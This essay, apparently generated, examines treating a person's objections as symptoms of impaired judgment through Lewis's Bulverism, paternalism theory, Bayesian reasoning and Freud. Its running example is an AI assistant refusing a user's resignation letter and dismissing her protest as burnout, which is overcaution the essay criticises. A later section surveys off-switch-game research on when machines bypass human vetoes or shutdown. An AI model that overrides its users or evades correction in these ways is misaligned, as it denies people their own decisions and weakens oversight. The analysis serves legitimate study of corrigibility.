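# Treating a User's Objections as Symptoms of Impaired Judgment

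## What it means to treat an objection as a symptom

Doctors, courts and social theorists often decide what is good for someone else, and AI assistants that answer personal questions now do so too. When the person objects, they may attribute the objection to distress, bias, illness or long adjustment to bad conditions, and give it less weight for that reason. Critics of psychoanalysis complained about this early in the twentieth century, and the same dispute has since come up in political theory, psychiatry and the design of chat assistants. Discounting an objection in this way is sometimes right, but it can leave people unable to correct other people's or an AI's mistakes about their lives.

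Here, a *judge* is anyone who decides what is good for another person, in or out of court. An *objection* is any disagreement, refusal or protest by that other person. *Impaired judgment* is a reduced ability to form beliefs or make choices about the matter at hand, whatever the cause. *Discounting* means giving an objection less weight because of a supposed defect in the person who makes it.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to draft a letter of resignation. She mentions that she has slept badly for weeks and that her manager has just turned down her second request for a transfer. The assistant suspects burnout, so it doesn't write the letter and suggests that she wait two weeks before deciding. She objects that she has been thinking about leaving since the spring, has eight months' savings, and wants the letter tonight. The assistant replies that such urgency is common in burnout and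 again suggests waiting.

The exchange doesn't show who is right. She may be exhausted and about to give up a job she would want back in a month, or she may have decided carefully and come only for help with the wording.

### Four responses to an objection

The assistant could have answered her claim to have eight months' savings by asking what she spends in a month and how much notice her contract requires. If the savings turned out to cover only three months, she would have a reason to wait that she could check for herself, and she could correct any mistakes in the assistant's figures.

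The assistant explained why she objected but didn't address the objection itself. C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, called this habit Bulverism. His essay on it first appeared in short form in the magazine *Time and Tide* in March 1941, and he read a longer version to the Socratic Club in February 1944, according to a reader's comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). Lewis named the habit after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and hears his mother reply that he says so because he is a man. The boy concludes that he doesn't need to refute an opponent and can simply assume the opponent is wrong, then explain the error.

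Lewis's main example against Bulver is a man who does his accounts and believes he has a large sum in the bank, while someone else wonders whether this is wishful thinking. Studying the man's psychology won't settle the question; someone has to check the arithmetic. His wishes matter only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case they may help explain the mistake. Lewis was writing against Freudians, who traced beliefs to complexes, and Marxists, who traced them to class interests. He asked both whether all thoughts are tainted or only some. If all are, then so are Freudianism and Marxism. If only some are, we still have to find out which, and Lewis saw no way to do that except by examining the arguments.

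Dismissing an objection because of what caused it is an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé is said to have got the ring structure of benzene from a dream about a snake biting its tail, but that isn't a reason to reject the structure. The user could make the same move against the assistant by replying that it advises delay because its developer trained it to avoid blame. That might well be true, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether she should resign.

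Still, Lewis's rule works better for arithmetic than for questions about what is good for a person. Anyone can redo a sum, but whether this user should resign depends partly on things only she can report, such as how bad the work has become and how much she would mind a year on less money. On those points she is giving testimony as well as arguing, so her condition affects how far others should rely on her word. If a jury learns that an alibi witness has sold false alibis at ten earlier trials, it should stop relying on his word, but it should not conclude that the accused was at the scene, since the alibi may be true this time.

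The same limit applies to the letter. If burnout has biased the user's account of her job, the assistant can no longer rely on that account, but this doesn't show that the job is tolerable or that she ought to stay. It also doesn't show that the decision belongs to someone else, which would take a separate argument about who has the right to make it.

Someone assessing a user's judgment can reasonably treat an objection as some evidence of impairment while still answering it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often impaired people make such an objection than unimpaired people do. If the user had said that she must leave by midnight because her colleagues could hear her thoughts, the content alone would have been cause for concern. A plain statement that she has made up her mind is very weak evidence, because people in good health say it all the time.

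A judgment is *self-sealing* when it counts every possible response, agreement or disagreement, as support for itself. Suppose the assistant takes her insistence as a sign of burnout, and would also have taken anger as irritability, a calm explanation as emotional numbness, silence as withdrawal, and agreement to wait as recognition of the problem. Nothing she could say would then count against the diagnosis. Of the four responses to an objection, only this one has that defect. Bulverism is a bad way to argue, but a person who commits it may still drop the explanation if the facts contradict it.

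The underlying idea is falsifiability. A claim is *falsifiable* when someone could name in advance an observation that would show it to be wrong. If a fortune-teller predicts that next Tuesday at noon a client will be doing whatever the client is doing at that moment, the prediction can't be wrong, and the client learns nothing from it. The same is true, though harder to notice, when a clairvoyant counts each success as proof of the gift and each failure as proof of interference.

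People who judge someone else's thinking rarely set out to argue like this, but they tend to start under pressure. The assistant may begin by claiming that the user is tired and would think differently after a rest, which can be tested. She answers that she has just had two weeks off and thinks exactly the same. If the assistant then says that no rest could cure her exhaustion, it has kept its diagnosis by making it untestable. Definitions can have the same effect. If "thinking clearly" comes to mean "being willing to wait", nobody who refuses to wait can be thinking clearly.

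A self-sealing judgment may still be true. The user may have burnout, and a doctor who examined her might find it. The examination would provide *independent evidence*, meaning evidence about impairment that does not rest on the disputed disagreement, and it could support or undermine the diagnosis even where her own words no longer can. It is also hard to tell from one exchange whether a judgment is self-sealing, because the assistant may have been weighing her objection as evidence, well or badly. To find out, we would need to know how it would have interpreted replies she did not give.

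### Why a judge cannot simply defer

Taking every objection at face value would avoid all this, but it would leave some users without help. A user might be drunk at two in the morning, in a manic episode in which eight months' savings feel endless, or typing what a jealous partner tells her to type. Adaptation can instead keep a user in a bad situation. Someone who has never had a decent employer may reject any suggestion that she leave because she has learned to want no more than she has.

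The classic case for deferring in most circumstances is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill gave two grounds for presuming that people know their own interests best. An adult cares more about his own well-being than almost anyone else does, and he knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can. Society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and outsiders may well misapply even the true ones to a particular case. Even if people choose badly, Mill argued, the mistakes they make against advice do less harm than letting others force on them what those others think good. He welcomed advice, even when it is pressed on someone who does not want it. By that standard, the assistant did nothing wrong in suggesting a two-week wait, even twice.

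Mill also made exceptions. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible, others may only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or "in some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents him from reflecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes Mill's position as a burden of proof, which falls on whoever wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind, or on whoever resists interference with a child.

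Much then depends on what counts as a "sound mind", and Mill knew people could abuse the term. In a footnote he complained about the trials that declared people unfit to manage their own affairs. Lawyers pried into a person's daily life and presented anything unusual to the jury as evidence of insanity, often with success. He added that in earlier days, when someone proposed burning atheists, charitable people would suggest putting them in a madhouse instead.

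Later critics have found Mill too trusting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed to passing desires, inner compulsion and subtle manipulation by others. Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, draws on behavioural economics and social psychology to argue that people are irrational so often that their choices defeat their own goals, and that governments should sometimes stop them. If she is right, Mill's point about knowledge loses some of its force, since a person can know what she wants and still be poor at getting it. But the argument applies better to means than to ends. It bears much more on whether the user has misjudged how long her savings will last than on whether she is wrong to prefer free time to a salary.

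### Soft and hard paternalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is *paternalistic* if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without that person's consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will make the person better off. Giving a user advice does not meet these conditions, but falsely telling her that her contract forbids her to resign would. Refusing to draft her resignation letter is a borderline case because she can write one herself. The encyclopedia includes a similarly uncertain case, in which a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal.

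The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exceptions into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism, which writers still debate. *Soft paternalism* permits interference when a choice is not voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* permits interference even when people know what they are doing and choose freely. Suppose the man at the damaged bridge speaks only Japanese and nobody present can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back until it was clear that he understood the danger, then let him cross even if it would kill him, while a hard paternalist might continue to hold him back.

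Feinberg accepted the soft view and rejected the hard one. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes his conclusion that the state may prevent self-regarding harmful conduct "only when it is substantially nonvoluntary", or when a temporary intervention is necessary. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that, for Feinberg, preventing people from harming themselves through conduct that is less than substantially voluntary is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition.

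Now suppose the assistant withholds the letter because it thinks resigning would be bad for her. If she is choosing freely and knows the facts, this is hard paternalism (if it is paternalism at all), and many liberals would reject any defence of it. With the added premise that burnout has impaired her judgment, the same act counts as soft paternalism, which Feinberg himself allowed, even though the assistant's reason hasn't changed and she still protests.

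*A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, Pope's 2002 dissertation, openly defends overriding competent people, but only under seven conditions. The harm must be significant, and the person's interest in the restricted conduct must be slight or irrational. No morally preferable and less restrictive alternative may be available. The interference must be likely to work, prevent more harm than it causes, and restrict no more than necessary. The seventh condition is strong evidence that the other six are met. Someone who has judged a person impaired can easily feel excused from meeting most of these conditions.

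Pope accuses Feinberg himself of stretching the category of soft paternalism to cover interference that is really hard paternalism, and quotes Silver, who wrote in 2002 that those who want to override a competent person can either deny that her wishes deserve respect or redefine competency until she lacks it. Feinberg at first gave paternalistic reasons no weight against autonomy, but by the last volume of his work on the criminal law he conceded that they always have some, though rarely enough to outweigh it. A strict ban on overriding competent adults probably increases the temptation to redefine competency, because someone who cannot bear to watch such an adult come to harm can then intervene only by finding her incompetent.

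The assistant may be trying in good faith to help, and the user's poor sleep and urgency do fit burnout. But the interference is paternalistic because she objects to it, and when the assistant reads her objection as a symptom, it also uses that objection as an excuse to interfere.

The judge can err by overriding a sound objection. Suppose she had thought the matter through and another employer wanted an answer by Friday; she then loses the post because of the delay. The judge can also err by yielding to an unsound objection, so that the assistant writes the letter, she sends it in the middle of a manic week, and she has no income when the episode ends. Both errors are hard to notice at the time, because a judge who expects symptoms sees protest at being overridden as another one, and a user who gets what she asked for says thank you and leaves. Mill's presumption amounts to accepting more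 errors of yielding to avoid errors of overriding, at least with adults, and it is most persuasive where the person can undo the choice.

The assistant also had options between refusing and complying. It could have drafted the letter with the date left blank, or set out the reasons for waiting above the draft. It needed a conclusion about her state of mind only to justify withholding the letter, not to give its advice or take either of these options.

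## When an objection is evidence of impairment and when it cannot be

The user who wants her resignation letter tonight has rejected the advice to wait. The assistant can use Bayes' rule to work out how much this should raise its estimate that she is impaired. The rule combines the *base rate*, which is the share of people in the relevant group who are impaired, with the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the objection is if she is impaired than if she is not.

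### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Suppose an assistant advises 1,000 users to put off a decision, and 50 of them (5%) are impaired. Of the impaired users 80% object, and so do 60% of the others, since plenty of healthy people dislike advice to wait. That makes 40 objections from impaired users and 570 from unimpaired ones. Someone who objects therefore has 40 chances in 610 of being impaired, or about 6.6%. With *I* for "impaired" and *O* for "objects", the same calculation is:

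P(I | O) = P(O | I) × P(I) / [P(O | I) × P(I) + P(O | not-I) × P(not-I)]

= 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.61 ≈ 0.066

Odds make the arithmetic quicker. The prior odds of impairment are 1 to 19, and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. Their product is 4 to 57, which is again a probability of 6.6%. The objection is evidence of impairment, but it raises the probability by only about 1.5 percentage points.

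The other 390 users accept the advice, and 10 of them are impaired, so acceptance lowers the estimate to about 2.6%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by how often each occurs (61% and 39% of the time), is exactly 5%, the assistant's starting estimate.

This happens whatever the numbers. Everyone either objects or doesn't, so the starting probability is a weighted average of the two later ones:

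P(I) = P(I | O) × P(O) + P(I | not-O) × P(not-O)

The weights add up to 1, so subtracting P(I) from both sides gives:

0 = [P(I | O) − P(I)] × P(O) + [P(I | not-O) − P(I)] × P(not-O)

If both answers are possible, both weights are positive, so the brackets must have opposite signs or both be zero. If objecting raises the probability of impairment, not objecting must lower it, and the rise and fall must be equal when weighted by their probabilities. In the example, a 61% chance of a 1.56-point rise offsets a 39% chance of a 2.44-point fall.

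Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, called this rule conservation of expected evidence. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives its older names as the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. In Yudkowsky's example, Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, argued in 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign, because it suggested that a hidden fifth column was waiting to strike all at once. Warren would surely have taken sabotage as evidence of a fifth column too. If so, the lack of sabotage had to be evidence against one, though perhaps only weak evidence, since patient saboteurs might stay quiet for months. The lack of sabotage could reasonably have made one large attack seem more likely than a series of small ones, but it favoured no plot at all over either.

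The rule allows two opposite replies to both be evidence of impairment, provided that some other reply is evidence against it. Frantic insistence and blank indifference might both be more common in people with burnout than in healthy people, but then healthy people must show some other reaction, such as mild annoyance, more often. Anyone who reasons this way needs to decide beforehand which replies belong in which group, because otherwise they can count almost any annoyance as frantic.

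### What the content of an objection adds

So far the assistant has recorded only whether the user objected. Suppose it also records what she said, and the objections (still 80% and 60%) divide as follows.

| Reply to the advice | Impaired users | Unimpaired users | Likelihood ratio | Probability of impairment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects without giving reasons | 66% | 39.98% | 1.65 | 8.0% |
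| Objects with detailed reasons that prove accurate | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Objects because colleagues can hear her thoughts | 4% | 0.02% | 200 | 91% |
| Accepts the advice | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 2.6% |

The remark about her colleagues raises the estimate to 91%, compared with 6.6% for objecting alone, while accurate, detailed reasons lower it. On these figures, a user who objects and turns out to have the savings she described is no more likely to be impaired than one who agrees to wait. An assistant that treats every objection as evidence of burnout would misread her accurate reasons, which are evidence against it.

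The 91% depends heavily on how rarely unimpaired users write such things. If 0.2% of them did so, as a joke or in fiction, it would fall to 51%. Anyone who judges impairment from strange content therefore needs some idea of how often that content has an innocent explanation.

### Three ways to break the rule

An objection cannot be evidence of impairment if agreement would have counted as evidence too. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described this reasoning in *Cautio Criminalis* (1631). An evil life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a good one, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. Fear in prison and calm in prison were both taken as proof as well. Spee met enough of the accused to see these opposite inferences, but someone who followed a single trial would have seen only one, which might have looked sensible. If a judge would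 raise the probability of guilt from 5% to 6.6% after either answer, the judge knows the result before asking, and should either have started at 6.6% or stay at 5%.

Researchers can look for this fault without knowing the right answers, because it makes changes in belief predictable. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, on questions from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the review of conference papers. A separate model rated how confident each answer was at the beginning and end of the reasoning. The researchers then checked whether the starting belief predicted the change, which it should not do for a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. Across models and types of question, beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On forecasting questions,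 where the true outcomes were available, this tendency was associated with lower accuracy.

None of those tasks involved a user's state of mind. The score also would not detect one version of the fault. The score is the slope of a line relating changes in belief to starting beliefs, so a judge who raised every estimate by two points would score zero. Detecting this error would also require checking whether the average change was zero.

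Judges can also count the same objection more than once. If the assistant multiplies the odds by 4/3 whenever the user repeats herself, its estimate of the probability that she is impaired passes 18% after five objections and 55% after eleven, though she has told it nothing new. It should instead consider how much more likely an impaired person is than an unimpaired one to object *again* after objecting and receiving the same answer. If nearly everyone in that position repeats the objection, the repetition has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Repetition doesn't strengthen her case for resigning either. Repeating the objection might be stronger evidence of impairment if she had ignored good new evidence from the assistant, but then changing her mind in response to that evidence would have to count as evidence against impairment.

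The hardest error to spot is raising the estimate of impairment because of the objection, then using that estimate to dismiss the objection. Part of this is legitimate, since an impaired person's word may deserve less weight. Suppose the assistant begins with even odds that waiting is better for the user. Unimpaired users object to 30% of good advice and 90% of bad advice, which averages 60% as before, while impaired users object 80% of the time whether the advice is good or bad. An objection from someone known to be unimpaired would cut the probability that waiting is better from 50% to 25%. This user has a 6.6% chance of being impaired after her objection is taken into account, so the probability should fall to 26.6%, which means her possible impairment only slightly weakens her objection.

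If the assistant instead dismisses the objection, it keeps treating its advice as sound, which makes the objection look stranger. If the advice were certainly good, only 30% of unimpaired users would reject it, and the probability of impairment would rise to 12.3%. This increase seems to justify ignoring her, but most of it comes from the assistant's confidence in its own advice. Independent evidence of impairment would avoid this circular reasoning.

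### Theories that protect themselves from criticism

A judge may make these mistakes alone or pick them up from a theory. *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day* (Boudry, 2013) uses a distinction that Boudry and Johan Braeckman drew in 2011. An *immunizing strategy* is an argument that someone brings in from outside a belief system to make it more or less immune to criticism. An *epistemic defense mechanism* has the same effect but is part of the system's structure.

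One example of an immunizing strategy could be an astrologer who has always worked from birth dates and brings up the moment of conception only after a prediction fails. Boudry points out that the astrologer forgets about conception whenever the birth date gives the right answer. As an example of a defense mechanism, he describes healers who judge whether they performed a ritual properly partly by whether the patient recovers. If the patient stays ill, they conclude that something went wrong with the ritual and keep believing in its power. The healers may be entirely sincere, and Boudry warns against taking words like "strategy" too literally.

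An immunizing strategy or a defense mechanism can protect a diagnosis from objections. The assistant would be improvising an immunizing strategy if it fell back on the claim that no rest could cure the user's exhaustion. A theory of burnout that counts denial as a symptom has a defense mechanism, and someone who applies it carefully and in good faith will still dismiss denials. *Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011) lists five types of such protection, including moving targets and invisible escape clauses. The target moves if "burnout" first means tiredness and then, once the user has rested, means disillusionment.

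Rescuing a theory with a new assumption isn't always a mistake. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams proposed an unseen planet, Neptune, which turned out to exist. Le Verrier later proposed another, Vulcan, to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers soon dropped it because nobody could explain why it would be invisible from Earth. Boudry complains that believers in pseudosciences, among which he includes Freud's psychoanalysis, infer a hidden cause from the very events it is meant to explain and have no other evidence for it.

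Denial may not be evidence of illness, even if a theory correctly predicts that ill people will deny being ill. Suppose 90% of people with a certain illness deny having it, and 99% of people without it do too. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.91, so a denial lowers a 5% estimate of the probability that someone is ill to 4.6%. The theory's prediction is correct, but it doesn't help distinguish ill people from healthy people, who deny having the illness slightly more often.

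### Warning people of the disagreement in advance

A judge can also try to weaken an objection before anyone makes it. Begby's *Evidential Preemption* (2021) examines statements of the form "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". Butzer's *Against Evidential Preemption* (2024) repeats one of Begby's examples. In 2015, the American commentator Bill O'Reilly told his audience that wages had fallen under President Obama, that Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, and that the real causes were machines replacing workers and the high cost of doing business. Before viewers heard Obama's explanation, O'Reilly had told them that it was coming and that it was wrong, without giving any argument against it.

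Begby thinks such a warning can make it rational, as well as psychologically easy, to discount what the opponents say. If I have good reason to trust a speaker on a matter, I also have reason to trust the speaker's grasp of all the evidence, including what others will cite. Begby also argues on Bayesian grounds that evidence I fully expect should change my belief less, because it is less surprising when it arrives.

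The philosopher Thomas Kelly objected that this gives too much power to whoever speaks first. If a coin toss decides which of two equally good experts I meet, and each warns me against the other, it would be absurd for the toss to settle what I believe. Begby agreed about the coin toss but defended a different case, in which I have good reason to trust one speaker and know nothing about the other's credentials.

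Butzer answers that listeners must take the disagreement into account when they are warned of it. If a professor of constitutional law tells me that other professors of constitutional law think the opposite, I have just learned that experts disagree, and I should lower my confidence then. Hearing one of them later may change little, but only because I have already taken the disagreement into account. The warning changes when I adjust my confidence, and any further effect comes from whatever reason I had to trust the speaker more than the opponents. This fits conservation of expected evidence, which implies that if hearing the other side would lower my confidence, being certain that I will hear it should lower my confidence now.

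Begby writes about warnings against other people, but an assistant could also warn a user against her own next thought. It could tell her that she will soon claim to have thought things through, and that people with burnout always do. When she then makes the claim, the assistant seems to have understood her. But in the invented figures, 61% of all users object, so predicting an objection takes no insight. A correct forecast would be evidence of burnout only if people with burnout made the claim more often than people without it, and even then the forecast would not answer her reasons.

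### The off-switch game

When a human vetoes a machine's action, the machine has the same problem as the assistant, because either the machine or the human may be wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. A robot is considering an action that is worth some amount *U* to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to get the human as much value as possible, but only the human knows *U*.

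If the human never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she stops the action only when it would have harmed her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*, even if it is nearly sure its action is good.

Now suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and the human makes the wrong decision at rate *e*:

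Value of acting at once: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

Value of waiting: 0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

Deferring is better only while the human's error rate, *e*, is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot gives the action a probability *p* above one half of being good, the threshold is 1 − *p*, so deferring helps only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be if it simply acted. When the robot is 90% confident, the human's error rate must be below 10%, and at 99% it must be below 1%.

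Whether the robot defers then depends heavily on how it estimates *e*. Suppose that 60 of 100 such actions are good and 40 are bad, and that the human errs 10% of the time. She rightly stops 36 of the bad actions and wrongly stops 6 of the good ones, for a total of 42 vetoes. The robot had forecast that each action was more likely to be good than bad. If it therefore counts every veto as an error, it estimates her error rate at 42% and stops deferring. Even a human who never erred would veto the 40 bad actions, which would put her estimated error rate exactly at the 40% threshold. No human can get this robot to defer, because it judges each veto by the forecast she is disputing.

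A better-designed robot would allow for its own mistakes. If it knew that only 60% of its actions were good, it could infer from the 42 vetoes that the human errs 10% of the time, which is the true rate. If it wrongly believed that 90% were good, the same 42 vetoes would imply that the human errs 40% of the time, four times the rate it could tolerate at that level of confidence. The robot would then stop deferring because of its overconfidence alone, even though its calculation isn't circular.

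Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should not always defer. A car that is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, they write, should not show the child a big red off switch. They also model an adult who errs mainly when little is at stake, and derive the robot's incentive to wait, Δ, when its beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of *U*, σ² is the variance of that estimate, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. E[π′] measures how much more likely she becomes to allow an action as its value to her rises. An uncertain robot has good reason to wait for a human whose decisions reflect her interests. This incentive shrinks as the robot's opinion becomes stronger or as she overrules it more often for reasons unrelated to her interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues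 conclude that a machine will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and of little use if it is underconfident.

### Criticism of the off-switch game

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of human error can give an AI reason to act without asking. In its example, Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90% sure she would want it. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her real preference, but once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. The threshold is so low because Alice would lose far more on average from a wrong refusal than from an unwanted booking. Neth's possible causes of a misleading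 answer include a noisy channel, lying and self-deception. Self-deception is what someone suspects when they treat an objection as a symptom of impaired judgment.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. At a 2% error rate, Rob would lose nothing by asking Alice, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. A machine may therefore appear attentive to someone even when no answer of hers could change its decision. Whether this is reasonable depends on Rob's starting beliefs, but the original model was meant to keep people safe without anyone having to get those beliefs exactly right.

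Other work has found similar limits. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows her to be irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human has limited rationality, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *Human Control* (2023) proves that machines of this type will respect shutdown requests, but the proof assumes, among other things, that people never make such a request when it isn't needed. Anyone who suspects that a person is impaired will reject that assumption from the start.

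Errors in a machine's model of a person can matter as much as the person's own errors. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied robots that infer what people want from their imperfect orders in *Should Robots be Obedient?* With an accurate model, such a robot serves an imperfectly rational person better than one that obeys every order, and it obeys less as it learns more. But a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should, while irrelevant extra features make it more obedient. For example, an assistant that judged jobs only by pay and security, and didn't consider how a manager treats people, might well attribute a user's wish to resign to poor judgment. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

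*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a human gives orders to a robot, and there is a 10% chance that a programming mistake has reversed a sign in the robot's account of what she values. In half of those cases, the robot ignores an order to shut down and she loses 50. Since the most she can gain is 2, the game has a negative expected value whatever orders she gives. If programmers instead hard-code the robot to stop when she tells it to, she can secure an expected value of 0.9. This protection fails if the robot finds a way to avoid situations in which she could stop it.

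The model also makes the human's decision the only source of information about what she wants, a limit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, study her, and then decide for itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a related objection, called "fully updated deference", against Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where the off-switch game originated. They argued that once the machine has learned all it can from watching people, it has no further reason to defer to them, even if it has learned the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute. An assistant that claims, after months of conversation, to know a user better than she knows herself would be in much the same position as that machine.

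A machine may have good reason to bypass a person's veto even when both are rational. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the human and the machine different information. In one of their examples, only the human knows which version of an operating system her computer runs, and only the machine knows which version a piece of code was written for. If the machine always asks before running the code, the best expected result is 1. The expected result rises to 1.75 if the machine asks only about newer code, which could crash the computer, and runs older code without asking, because a mismatch there does little damage. They also show that giving the human more information can make it optimal for the machine to defer less. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from a bypassed veto that the person's judgment was impaired.

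If the veto is hard-coded, as Carey suggests, nobody has to estimate the human's error rate, but the car would also stop when the toddler told it to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because how people want a machine to respond to a shutdown request may depend on the situation. Someone still has to specify those circumstances, and if the machine may decide when a person is too impaired for her veto to count, it again has to estimate her error rate.

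## Resistance in psychoanalysis

Psychoanalysts have a theoretical reason to expect objections. Sigmund Freud, the neurologist who founded psychoanalysis, held that people keep unbearable wishes and memories out of consciousness, which he called *repression*, and that these return in disguise as symptoms, dreams and slips of the tongue. The analyst asks the patient to say whatever comes to mind, infers what the patient has repressed, and tells the patient. Because the repression is still active, the analyst expects the patient to oppose hearing it. Freud called this opposition *resistance*.

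His theory therefore predicts that patients will often reject a correct interpretation. They will also reject a wrong one, so, as with denials of illness, a rejection isn't evidence that the interpretation is correct, even if the theory predicted it. An analyst would need another way to tell which interpretations were true.

### "It's not my mother"

Freud's best-known example of reading a denial as an admission comes from his paper "Negation" (1925), which *The Birth of Thinking From the Spirit of Negation* (Dioguardi, 2022) quotes at length. A patient says of a person in a dream, "It's not my mother," and Freud concludes that it is his mother. Freud ignores the "not", as if the patient had said that his mother did come to mind but he would rather not count the association. Another patient says that Freud will now expect an insult, though none is intended, and Freud infers that an insulting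 idea has just come up. On this view, a repressed thought can reach consciousness as long as the person denies it. Freud compared the "no" to a stamp reading "Made in Germany", because it shows where the thought came from.

The inference has some force because the patient brought up his mother himself. The philosopher Alenka Zupančič, writing in e-flux, limits the inference to such cases. Kinnucan (2012), in *The Beginning of No*, defends it by comparing the patient to someone who reports that his mother was not in her room. That person doesn't list the other things that weren't there, so we can tell he had her in mind. In the same way, the patient who rules out his mother must have thought of her.

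That much seems right, but it shows only that the thought occurred, whereas Freud concluded that the figure in the dream *was* the mother. The patient may have considered her and found that she didn't fit. He may also have known what analysts tend to suggest and answered in advance. A 2025 essay in Philosophy World Democracy reads his remark as a rhetorical denial addressed to the analyst. If the user who wanted her resignation letter had begun with "I'm not burned out", the assistant could have inferred that she had thought of burnout but not that she had it, since people who have correctly rejected a diagnosis write the same thing.

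In the same paper, Freud also recommends setting a trap by asking patients what they would consider the most unlikely thing in the situation. Zupančič (2017) discusses this device too. Freud wrote that patients who name something are almost always right. But patients can only answer the question by naming something, so the analyst could not learn from any answer that nothing was repressed.

If the first patient then agreed that the figure was his mother, Freud would still not have considered the matter closed. He thought a patient could accept a repressed thought intellectually while the repression continued, so a "yes" was doubtful as well.

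### Freud's reply to the charge of "Heads I win, tails you lose"

Twelve years later, in *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud (1937) answered a scientist who had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose" by treating a patient's agreement with an interpretation as showing that it is right, and disagreement as resistance, which also shows that it is right. Freud called the accusation unjust, though he admitted that a patient's "no" is not usually enough to make an analyst give up an interpretation.

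The paper is about *constructions*, in which the analyst tells the patient about a part of his early life that he has forgotten. An interpretation explains only a single slip or association. In Freud's example of a construction, the patient thought himself the sole owner of his mother until a baby arrived. She then went away for some time, and his feelings towards her became mixed. Freud compared the analyst to an archaeologist who rebuilds a house from its foundations, but thought the analyst had an advantage because everything essential survives somewhere in the mind.

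Freud's defence is that analysts don't take a "yes" at face value either. It may mean that the patient recognises the truth, but it may also mean nothing, or help the patient keep a further truth hidden. It has value only if the patient immediately produces new memories that complete and extend the construction. A "no" is worth even less. In rare cases it is legitimate dissent, but far more often it expresses resistance, which something else in the treatment may have provoked. Freud says that a "no" is not evidence that the construction is correct. Because every construction covers only a fragment of the past, he thinks the only safe conclusion to draw from a "no" is that the construction is incomplete.

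If analysts followed this account, the charge that they count both "yes" and "no" in favour of the same conclusion would fail as worded, because they would learn almost nothing from either answer. But Freud's reading of "no" still protects the analyst, because it treats the answer as a reason to add to the construction without removing anything. A patient who had never been jealous of a baby could not get the jealousy taken out of it by saying so. Freud allows for legitimate dissent but doesn't explain how an analyst would recognise it.

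Freud relied on reactions he thought patients did not control, rather than on their direct answers. One was the remark "I've never thought of that", which he translated without hesitation as an admission that he was right about the unconscious. Another was an association that resembled the construction. In his example, a colleague had brought his wife to Freud because she refused to sleep with him. Freud was warning her that her refusal could damage her husband's health or their marriage when the husband interrupted to say that an Englishman whose brain tumour Freud had diagnosed "has died too". Freud took the "too" to mean that he was right again.

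Freud thought a slip of the tongue could confirm an interpretation even while the patient was denying it. He had suggested that the name "Jauner" in one patient's dreams stood for *Gauner*, a swindler. The patient objected that this was too far-fetched, but said "jewagt" instead of *gewagt*, making the same substitution of "j" for "g". Another patient intended to say that ten dollars meant nothing to him, but said "ten shillings". Freud also wrote that when patients get worse in treatment because of guilt or a need to suffer, a correct construction clearly aggravates their symptoms, while a wrong one changes nothing.

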